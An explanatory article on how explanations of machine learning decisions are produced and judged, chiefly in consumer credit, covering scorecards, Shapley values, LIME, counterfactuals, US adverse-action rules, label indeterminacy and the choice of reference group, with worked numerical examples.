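# Explanations of machine learning decisions: reference, error, consistency and drift

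## How a model's decision comes to have an explanation

A machine learning model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases so that it can make a prediction from the facts of a new one. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and doctors use them to estimate whether a patient has a disease. An explanation of a model's decision describes how the result depended on those facts: which ones counted for or against the person, or which changes to them would have changed the result. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, someone runs a second procedure on the finished model to produce the explanation, and that procedure involves its own choices.

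Consumer credit shows the whole process most clearly, since US lenders have to tell the people they refuse why.

### From a credit file to a refusal

A credit file records accounts, balances and payment dates. The lender condenses it into features, the numbers or categories that the model takes as inputs. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US nonprofit FinRegLab drew up with a group of banks, lists the usual ones: whether the applicant has paid on time, how much of the available credit is in use (the utilisation), how long the accounts have been open, what kinds of credit they include, and how many are new. The model combines the features into a score, which the lender compares with a cut-off.

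In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a decision rule that their bank, Wells Fargo, might apply. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the lender declines the application if that probability is above a threshold. The researchers prefer to explain the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default, because lenders usually fit their models on that scale.

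The score does not always determine the decision by itself. In FinRegLab's example, a lender might approve everyone above 700, reject everyone below 600 and send the people in between for further analysis. Some lenders also refuse anyone with a bankruptcy in the past two years, whatever the score. For a person refused under that rule, even a perfect explanation of the score would not explain the refusal.

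The simplest scoring model in wide use is the scorecard, which gives points for each feature and adds them up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes where the points come from. The lender sorts each feature into bands and works out how common each band is among past defaulters relative to everyone else. If 20 percent of defaulters fall into a band and only 5 percent of non-defaulters do, the ratio is 4, and its logarithm, about 1.39, is the band's "weight of evidence". The lender then multiplies this weight by a number that a regression supplies for each feature, and converts the result into points, with fewer points for riskier bands. A band's weight of evidence does not depend on the applicant's other features, which is crude but makes the scorecard easy to explain. For example, a utilisation of 85 percent gets the same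 weight in a clean fifteen-year file as in a two-year file full of late payments.

Suppose a lender has a scorecard with three features and approves anyone who reaches 150 points. One applicant gets 110. To find out why, the lender looks at people who only just passed:

| Feature | Applicant | Average of barely approved applicants | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment history | 60 | 65 | 5 |
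| Card utilisation | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Length of history | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Total | 110 | 152 | 42 |

Utilisation accounts for 35 of the 42 missing points, so it is the top reason. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's interpretation of the rules on credit notices, accepts this method as one way of choosing reasons. The lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark. These people are the reference point, and a lender could choose a different group.

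### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

The right-hand column of the table is, apart from its sign, a feature attribution: a list giving each input a number for its contribution to one model output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods all produce a sum of the same form:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z_i$$

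Here d is the number of features, φ₀ is a starting value, and φᵢ is the contribution of feature i. The variable zᵢ is 1 if the applicant's own value for that feature counts and 0 if it does not. In the credit example, φ₀ is 152 and the three contributions are −5, −35 and −2. When every zᵢ is 1, the sum is 110, the applicant's score. When only the zᵢ for utilisation is 1, the sum is 152 − 35 = 117.

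Finding the contributions takes no thought in a scorecard. It does in a model whose features interact, as they do in most machine learning models. A recent missed payment may signal much less risk on a card that the person rarely uses than on one in constant use, FinRegLab notes. How much of that effect belongs to the missed payment, and how much to the use of the card? Lloyd Shapley answered a question of this kind in 1953, about players who must divide the winnings of a game that they played together. His rule lets the players join one at a time, records how much the total changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order of joining. Applied to a model, it gives feature i the Shapley value

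$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the set of all d features, and S is any group of them that leaves out i, including the empty group.
- |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 and 0! = 1.
- v is the value function, the rule that says what the model outputs when only some of the inputs are known. In the credit example, v(S) is the score of a profile that takes the features in S from the applicant and the others from the reference.
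- The square bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the group S.
- The fraction is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, read it as a probability: if the features line up in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S stand ahead of i.

With three features, the weight is 1/3 when feature i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which one other feature has already joined, and 1/3 when i joins last. These weights add up to 1.

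Now let the model be additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms, one per feature: f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). Write x for the applicant and r for the reference. When feature i joins, its own term changes from gᵢ(rᵢ) to gᵢ(xᵢ) and no other term moves. The bracket is therefore the same for every group S, and since the weights add up to 1,

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - g_i(r_i)$$

This is the case's points minus the reference's points. The score drops by 35 whether utilisation joins first (from 152 to 117) or last (from 145 to 110), so averaging over orders changes nothing. Nair and colleagues derive the same difference for additive models from first principles, before they introduce Shapley values. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee get the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, provided that the features are independent.

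When features interact, the averaging in the Shapley value can give the largest share to a feature that isn't the most useful one to correct. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant whose short history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would have removed the full 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. There is still a case for the split, because the Shapley value is meant to share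 out a difference, and without the split the lender would count the same 4 units twice.

The name SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, comes from Lundberg and Lee. They proved that once the value function is fixed, only the Shapley values meet three conditions together: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it at least as much in every combination. The proof does not determine which value function to use, and that choice can change the answer a good deal. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible group of features, which means 8 groups for three features and more than a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, software samples some of the groups or takes shortcuts that depend on the type of model.

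### Surrogates, and one case against the whole model

Another approach is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one, and to read the simple one instead. The best-known version is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any model that sorts cases into classes. It works on one case at a time:

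1. Describe the case by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random, and record what the model predicts for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to those predictions, so that the weighted squared error is small.

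The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In the paper's medical example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The explanation has the same additive form as the sum above, but Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights do not give Shapley values.

A local explanation of this kind covers one case and its surroundings, while a global one covers the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally and not locally, or the other way round. In the credit example, the full table of points for every band is a global explanation of the scorecard, and the applicant's three shortfalls are a local one. Payment history might well be the best predictor of default across all the lender's customers, but it accounts for only 5 of this applicant's 42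 points.

Local explanations can still expose a fault in the whole model that its accuracy does not reveal. One of the paper's classifiers, which labeled online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, got 94 percent of unseen posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

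Surrogates have a poor reputation for explaining credit refusals. Early on, some lenders fitted a simple regression to their machine learning model's outputs and took the reasons from the regression. FinRegLab advises against using such proxies for notices because they cannot accurately measure how much each variable counts in the real model. LIME's local fit should help, but Nair and colleagues object that a refused applicant and an approved one can be far apart, so a straight-line fit around the refused applicant may not hold for the approved one.

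### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which input changes would have produced a different decision, whereas attributions and surrogates divide up a result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. Under their definition, all other variables stay constant and the change is ideally the smallest that works, though they think several different counterfactuals are often more helpful than the single closest one. They want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The lender can provide them without revealing how the model works inside.

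In the credit example, the applicant needed 40 more points. They could have scored 60 on utilisation instead of 20, or 55 on utilisation and 65 on payment history. The top reason, utilisation, is correct as an attribution, but an applicant who raised only that score to the average for barely approved applicants would still be refused, because the extra 35 points would bring the total from 110 to only 145.

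A person also cannot change points directly. Recourse, the changes a person can make to get a better decision from a model, requires actions in the world, and those actions have side effects. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses income and length of employment. Someone who raises their income by taking a new job also resets their length of employment, so they can follow the advice to earn more and still not get a better decision.

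### From numbers to a notice

A refused applicant normally receives a few reason codes, which are short standard phrases such as "high card balances", rather than a list of numbers or a counterfactual. FinRegLab describes one way to produce them. The lender chooses a reference group, computes how much each variable contributes to the gap between the applicant and that group, assigns every variable to a phrase, adds up the contributions under each phrase, and prints the few phrases with the largest totals.

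Adding up the contributions of related variables can change which reasons a notice gives. In the framework's worked case, the four largest contributions (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15) all concern late payments on cards, so an ungrouped notice would give the same reason four times. With grouping, late payments total 0.7, and the list also includes high utilisation (0.2), unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). The framework treats these sums as valid because Shapley values can be added. Sudjianto and Burakov note that if the lender treats a group of variables as a single player from the start, the group's Shapley value is in general not the sum of its members' separate values. The two agree in a scorecard but may differ in a model with interactions, so the order of the reasons could depend on which one the lender computed.

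The wording of the reasons then omits most of the remaining arithmetic. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. Barocas and colleagues contrast the typical reason, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", with a counterfactual that gives the exact sum. They think the two differ in purpose as well as precision. Such reasons show people what counted most against them, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough. It may leave out a serious factor against them because some other change was easier.

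The applicant with 110 points gets a letter citing card utilisation, and could fairly ask four questions about it. The first is what the explanation describes. Card utilisation accounts for 35 of the 42 points between this applicant and an average of other people, but the lender refused the application because it was 40 points short of the cut-off, and neither gap is the applicant's actual chance of defaulting. The second is whether the explanation is right. Anyone can check the subtraction with three columns of points, but a model with hundreds of interacting features offers no such table. The third is whether the explanation is repeatable, since a second run of the software, another method, or another model that predicts defaults equally well might put payment history first. The fourth is whether it will last. The applicant may spend a year paying down the cards, and by then the lender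 may have a new model, a different cut-off and a different group of people who only just pass.

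## Which thing the explanation is about

A lender that writes "we refused you because of your income" could mean at least five things. It could mean that the income figure lowered the applicant's score, or that a higher figure would have led to approval. It could mean that the lender has a rule, separate from the score, against lending to anyone who earns below a certain amount. It could mean that people on low incomes often fail to repay, which is a claim about borrowers rather than software. Or it could mean that the model gives income a lot of weight because of the past loans its developers trained it on. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

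An explanation target is the thing an explanation is about. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, use the philosophers' word for it, *explanandum*, and call whatever the explanation points to the *explanans*. In the lender's sentence, the refusal is the explanandum and the income is the explanans. Freiesleben and König think much of the confusion in explainable AI (XAI) arises because the explanandum is unclear. It might be the model's prediction, the real quantity that the model predicts, or a part of the model. The explanans can be just as unclear. "Income" might mean the number in the lender's file or what the applicant really earns. If a clerk typed 3,000 instead of 30,000, the typed number, rather than the applicant's real earnings, explains the refusal.

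The five readings need different checks:

| Target | What "because of your income" means | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | The income figure lowered the score | Recompute the score with another figure |
| Decision | Another figure would have taken the score past the cut-off | Recompute the score and compare it with the cut-off |
| Deployed system | A policy rule or a human reviewer turned the application down over income | Read the policy and the case file |
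| Outcome | Low income goes with default, or causes it | Follow borrowers and see who defaults |
| Training process | The past loans and their labels led the model to weigh income this way | Retrain the model on other data or labels |

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same point about language models as accounts of human choices. Until someone states the target, nobody can choose evidence that would count for or against the account.

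### The score and the decision

The attribution in the scorecard example explained the score. It attributed 35 points of the 42-point gap between the applicant and people who barely passed to utilisation, 5 to payment history and 2 to length of history.

With the decision as the target, the output is 1 for an approval (150 points or more) and 0 for a refusal. The question is now which features turn the 0 into a 1 as they move from the applicant's values to the reference values:

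| Features moved to the reference values | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 110 | Refuse |
| Payment history | 115 | Refuse |
| Utilisation | 145 | Refuse |
| Length of history | 112 | Refuse |
| Payment history and utilisation | 150 | Approve |
| Payment history and length of history | 117 | Refuse |
| Utilisation and length of history | 147 | Refuse |
| All three | 152 | Approve |

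The decision flips only when payment history and utilisation have both moved (110 + 5 + 35 = 150). The Shapley value averages over the six orders in which the three features can move. In three of them payment history moves after utilisation and flips the decision, and in the other three utilisation flips it. Length of history gets a share of zero because it never changes the decision. Payment history and utilisation each get one half, so a shortfall of 5 points now counts as much as a shortfall of 35.

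Voting works the same way. If three parties hold 35, 5 and 2 seats and a bill needs 40 votes, the party with 5 seats is as indispensable as the one with 35. Game theorists call this a weighted voting game. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that exact Shapley values for such games are very hard to compute in general, though workable methods exist when the weights are moderate whole numbers.

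The shares also depend on exactly where the pass mark lies. With the same applicant and the same reference values, they come out as follows:

| Pass mark | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 145 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 147 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 150 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 152 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The attribution for the score is 5, 35 and 2 in every row. That stability is a good reason to report it. The attribution also preserves the size of each shortfall, which is lost in the decision shares.

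Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining a prediction and explaining a decision are different tasks. They imagine an applicant who learns that income and loan amount had the largest weights in a refusal. The weights do not show whether changing one of them would have been enough, whether it would have taken both, or whether even both would have failed. They do not blame the methods, which were not designed to explain decisions. They define an explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them change, but not when only some of them do. In the scorecard, payment history and utilisation together are such a set, as long as "change" means a move to the reference values. An applicant who could score 60 on utilisation would not need to change payment history.

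A decision can also depend on information the model never receives. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that a lender may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough. Suppose an applicant has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and a default costs the lender 60 of every 100 lent. At 8 percent interest the expected profit is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2, so the lender approves. At 6 percent it is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 60 = −0.6, so the lender refuses. The applicant and the predicted risk are the same in both cases. The decision changed because the interest rate did, but the interest rate would not appear in any attribution of the risk score.

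Even without a cut-off, an attribution can miss what settled the result. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when it is 0. Take a case where both inputs are 1. The value function in the original SHAP method is the average output given the known inputs, and here it is 3/4 when neither is known, 1 when only the first is known, 5/4 when only the second is known, and 1 when both are. The two Shapley values are therefore

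$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac54\right)=0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac54-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac12\left(1-1\right)=\tfrac14$$

The input that alone guarantees the output gets zero credit, while all the credit goes to an input that cannot change the output. They call this a critical flaw and build a different value function on a logical test of which inputs, once fixed, guarantee the prediction. The zero can also be read more mildly, as a correct description of how the average output changes as the inputs become known, but that is probably not what most people want to know when they ask why a model gave a result.

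### The part of the system that refused

US law allows for the fact that a score does not always settle the decision by itself. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, in the version effective from July 21, 2026, comments 9(b)(2)-6 to -8 tie the reasons in a notice to whichever part of the process turned the applicant down:

- If the score led to the refusal, the reasons must relate to factors that the system scored.
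- If the application passed the scoring stage and a person then refused it, the reasons must relate to the factors that this person reviewed, even if the model had scored them too.
- If the score fell into a "gray band" between approval and denial, and a person refused the application after a review, the reasons must come from both.
- If a single fact triggered an automatic denial, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, the lender must disclose that fact.

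Suppose that the lender in the example sends everyone between 140 and 160 points to a loan officer, and that officers can also stop applications that score higher. The explanation for the applicant with 110 points should cover only the scored factors. If an officer refuses someone with 150 points, the explanation should cover both the scored factors and the officer's reasons. Someone with 170 points may lose the loan because the officer could not verify their income. An attribution of their score would mislead them because they are 18 points above the reference, so it might show every feature in their favour. The score and the refusal can also come from separate companies. In the case behind the EU Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a credit agency computed the score and a phone company refused the contract.

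Another comment, 9(b)(2)-9, applies the distinction to credit scores. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score in refusing someone to disclose the score and up to four key factors that hurt it, or five if recent inquiries are among them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, this disclosure does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

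Within the scoring component, though, the commentary allows reasons that describe the score rather than the refusal. A lender that ranked the shortfalls as in the previous section and had room for four reasons could list all three features, even though the 2-point shortfall for length of history did not affect the refusal.

A human reviewer's reasons raise another problem. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. They concede that people often supply only justifications and may not know their actual reasons. The commentary calls for an explanation, since it wants the factors that the reviewer "actually reviewed". This is hard to enforce because a loan officer who has already seen a file cannot judge it afresh with a different income, whereas anyone with access to the model can rerun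 it that way.

### From the model to the world

The commentary requires lenders to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. A notice can therefore be correct without containing much information about who repays loans. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) makes the same distinction in its test for explainable models. Under this test, an explanation is a claim about what some part of a model does, together with evidence that the part does it. The model doesn't have to be right about the world, so it can be "inherently explainable but wrong".

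People who read explanations rarely distinguish claims about the model from claims about the world. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that these methods describe the model by default, yet often lead users to believe that the system has real insight into the world. In credit scoring, readers can easily go from "high utilisation lowered your score" to "high utilisation makes people default", and then to "you would have defaulted".

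*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out when statements about a model support statements about the world. It distinguishes auditing a model, where the examiner distrusts it and looks for faults, from using the model to learn about the thing it predicts. Its running example uses the grades of students in Portuguese schools. A simple regression predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with an average grade in Portuguese, plus 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese. The 0.77 can be read directly as the strength of the association between the two grades, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features cuts the mean squared error on new students from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its internal weights corresponds to anything about students.

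Their solution is to put questions to the network as a whole. If its developers train it to minimise squared error, the best model it could become is m(x), the average outcome among all cases with features x. Some questions about the world can be answered from m. For instance, the average mathematics grade Y of students with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ is

$$E[Y \mid X_p] = E[\,m(X) \mid X_p\,]$$

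which means taking the students with that Portuguese grade and averaging the model's predictions for them. Two errors can spoil the answer: the trained network is not the ideal m, and the average uses a limited number of students. In the example, the estimate is precise for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 and may be far off outside that range, where students are few. Even this depends on an assumption that nobody can test, namely that the learning procedure would find the ideal model on average over many training sets. The inputs also have to be realistic, a condition that researchers often discuss under the slogan "true to the model or true to the data".

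By this standard, a well-fitted credit model could support the claim that borrowers with high utilisation default more often, but not that high utilisation causes the defaults, because a model trained to predict learns only associations. Freiesleben and colleagues allow a few exceptions, including when the model's inputs are causally independent of each other and all cause the outcome, and when the recorded variables are enough to adjust for every common cause of the input and the outcome. A credit file is unlikely to qualify, since it may not record a job loss, which could both raise someone's card balances and make them default.

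Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the standard formula for what such an omission does to a linear model. Let X₁ be a recorded input and X₂ an omitted one, with true coefficients β₁ and β₂. The coefficient b₁ that a regression on X₁ alone would find, given unlimited data, differs from β₁ by

$$b_1 - \beta_1 = \beta_2\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)}$$

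In one example, X₁ is a test score, X₂ is the quality of an applicant's schooling, and the model predicts how well the applicant will do at university. Good schooling goes with high test scores and also helps at university, so the coefficient on test scores includes part of the effect of schooling. The prediction may still be accurate, but a university that takes a low test score as a sign of limited capacity to learn is partly penalizing the applicant for poor schooling. Neither an explanation that reports the coefficient faithfully nor more data of the same kind will reveal this.

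Philosophers disagree about what stands between a model and an understanding of the world. The obvious suspect is that nobody can follow how a large neural network works. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that this matters less than "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain. The argument compares three networks that are equally opaque:

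- One detects melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already know a great deal about how the look of a mole relates to cancer, so the network can add to what they understand.
- One predicts diseases from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which its developers put down to the routine screening that many patients get. To some extent, it seems to have tracked doctors' decisions to order tests.
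- One guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91 percent of the time, and did so for women 83 percent of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, although many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such pictures.

If opacity were the main obstacle, we should learn about equally much from all three, and Sullivan thinks we clearly don't. The last one also shows that accuracy does little to support a claim about causes.

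Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan credits these models with too much explanatory power. On Jensen's account, they are phenomenological models, which capture real regularities in data without revealing the causal mechanism that produces them. This seems the better description of credit scoring. Few people doubt that high utilisation goes with default, but it may reflect a lost job, a medical bill or careless spending, and the model can predict default without distinguishing between them. The disagreement makes little difference to someone reading a refusal letter, because Sullivan, Jensen, and Freiesleben and colleagues all hold that support for a causal claim has to come from outside the explanation.

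### Outcomes that nobody observed

All of this assumes that the recorded outcomes are right, but for many high-stakes decisions, many outcomes are never recorded. If the lender refuses the applicant with 110 points, nobody will find out whether they would have repaid. Developers can leave such people out of the training data or estimate what they would have done, and either choice depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, use the term "label indeterminacy" for cases where some true labels are unknowable and there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in.

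One study covered 2,676 patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of them, so it is impossible to know whether those patients would have recovered. The researchers tried ten ways of handling these patients in the data and trained models on the results. The models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known, so testing on those patients would not have exposed the models' differences on the rest. For 19.6 percent of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one method led to a prediction of no chance of recovery while another led to a predicted chance above 10 percent.

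Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, looked at what this does to explanations as well. They used 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Defendants whom a judge refuses bail nearly always appear, because they are in jail: only 0.01 percent of them did not. Their record of appearing reveals nothing about what they would have done if free. The study tried five ways of dealing with detained defendants:

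1. Keep the recorded label, as if they would have appeared anyway.
2. Label them all as failures to appear, as if the judges had been right to detain them.
3. Leave them out.
4. Leave them out, and give more weight to released defendants of the kinds that judges usually detain.
5. Give them labels based on the most similar released defendants.

Options 3 and 4 gave almost identical predictions, but the others differed substantially. Changing the labels affected the predictions more than switching among three types of model. It also changed which features mattered. The researchers ranked the features of one model type, XGBoost (a large set of small decision trees), by how much each improved the predictions during training. Nine features were in the top 15 under all five options, and the leading offence and the type of attorney were always in the top three. Another twelve features were in the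 top 15 under at most three options.

The overlap is considerable, and these rankings describe whole models rather than explain single cases. The models were also weak, scoring between about 10 and 11 for defendants whose behaviour the courts had observed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Still, the experiment shows how an explanation can be faithful to a model but uninformative about the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Under option 1, a serious charge could lower the predicted risk of failing to appear only because people facing that charge were in jail on the day of the hearing. An attribution would correctly show that the charge lowered the risk score, but a judge would be wrong to conclude from this that such defendants are reliable.

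Here the training process is the better thing to explain. A defendant's risk score depends partly on which of five ways the developers chose to label detained people, and the study found that this choice alone changed the predictions for individual defendants. No list of features will include this choice, because it is not a fact about the defendant. It is also very hard to contest. A defendant can prove that the file names the wrong offence, but Steging and Zbiegień point out that nobody can prove what they would have done if a judge had released them.

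## What the case is compared with

Even when everyone agrees on the target, an attribution depends on a comparison. It divides among the inputs the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for something else, so it explains why the model gave this output rather than the other. Someone has to choose what the case is compared with. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that it makes no sense to ask how far each input is responsible for an output until someone has specified what the input should be instead.

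Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Explain Without Context*, use a model that estimates a footballer's market value from ratings of his skills. They explained its estimate for a goalkeeper whose reflexes were rated 82. Compared with all footballers, his reflexes raised the estimate more than anything else, because most players are not goalkeepers and have poor goalkeeping reflexes. Compared with other goalkeepers, they raised it by less, and compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, they lowered it. All three results are correct, but a goalkeeper who wants to know what to work on needs the last one.

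### Three references, three top reasons

The credit applicant with 110 points scored 60 for payment history, 20 for utilisation and 30 for length of history. The reference so far has been the average of barely approved applicants. Now suppose that the lender's applicants as a whole average 90, 40 and 45 points on the three features, and that the most anyone can score is 100, 70 and 90. The applicant's shortfalls are then:

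| Reference (points) | Payment history | Utilisation | Length of history | Top reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely approved applicants (65, 55, 32) | 5 | 35 | 2 | Utilisation |
| All applicants (90, 40, 45) | 30 | 20 | 15 | Payment history |
| Maximum points (100, 70, 90) | 40 | 50 | 60 | Length of history |

The applicant, the scorecard and the score are the same in every row. In an additive model, changing the reference from r to r′ changes each shortfall by r′ᵢ − rᵢ for every applicant. Moving from the first row to the second adds 25 points to the shortfall on payment history and subtracts 15 from the shortfall on utilisation, a relative change of 40 points. This applicant's shortfall on utilisation was only 30 points larger in the first row, so payment history has the larger shortfall in the second.

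US rules allow a lender to use either of the comparisons in the first two rows. Comment 9(b)(2)-5 in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with the average of people at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average of all applicants. The lender can calculate these averages while developing the scoring system or while using it, so updating them may change the reasons it gives even if the model stays the same. The comment also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

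It does not define "substantially similar". With only three features, a notice can list them all, so the choice of row affects only their order, but with dozens of features the choice could determine which reasons appear.

Some lenders use the third row. According to FinRegLab, the maximum appeals to them because it stays the same when a lender moves its cut-off in response to the economy or to competitors. Nair and colleagues also call it common practice to set the reference at or near the highest values of the predictors, though they think a median would arguably be more reasonable. The example suggests why. Even the average applicant is 10, 30 and 45 points short of the maximum, so length of history would be the top reason for them too. A feature with many points that few people earn will be the top reason for almost everyone.

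The three rows suit different questions. The maximum shows where an applicant lost the most points, regardless of the cut-off. The average of all applicants shows how this applicant differs from a typical one, which may have little to do with a refusal. If a lender approves only the best tenth of its applicants, a refused applicant could be above average on every feature and have no shortfall to report. The barely approved group seems the best match for the question "why was I refused?" because only it is tied to the cut-off. But people near a cut-off are an unusual mix. In the example, they make up for poor payment records with low card use, so the applicant, whose record is also poor, is only 5 points behind them on payment history.

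According to FinRegLab, much SHAP software uses a random sample of the data behind the model as its default reference. Many lenders override that and use approved applicants, since the notice has to explain a denial. Others use the "through the door" population, meaning everyone who applies. Approved applicants include people far above the cut-off, so they do not quite match either of the two benchmarks in the comment.

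Nair and colleagues think the reference most favourable to the applicant would be the nearest profile that the lender would approve, as in a counterfactual explanation. Its drawbacks, in their view, are that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and that a lender may struggle to explain to customers why each of them has a different reference.

The applicant is unlikely to find out which reference the lender chose, because a credit notice only has to name the factors. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference along with the result.

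### Three value functions

In a scorecard, a lender can replace a group of people with a single row of average points, but this does not work in a model whose features interact. The software has to fill in actual values for the features that have not yet joined the set being evaluated, and the value function is the rule for choosing them. In the notation used here, x_S is the case's own values on the features in set S, and S̄ is all the other features. X is a random member of the reference group, and E is an average over that group. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three rules.

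The single-baseline rule takes the missing values from one reference profile r:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

The interventional rule, also called marginal, takes the missing values from each member of the reference group in turn and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional rule averages only over people who share the values already known:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

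Suppose we know only that an applicant has a fifteen-year credit history, and the model also uses the number of past loans. The interventional rule fills in that number from everybody, including people who opened their first account last year. The conditional rule fills it in only from others with fifteen-year histories. If the features were statistically independent, the two rules would give the same result.

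Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, show how the first two rules are related. With n people in the reference group, the interventional Shapley value is the average of n single-baseline ones:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \phi_i^{(k)}$$

Here φᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the contribution of feature i when person k is the only reference. The average of these contributions can differ from the result for every person in the group. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, the case is at (2, 2), and the reference group is two people at (0, 2) and (2, 0). Input 1 gets all 4 units of the difference when the first person is the reference, and input 2 gets all 4 when the second person is. The average gives each input 2, which matches neither comparison. Using the average person, at (1, 1), as the reference would instead give each input 1.5, because the model's output there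 is 1 and the difference to divide is 3.

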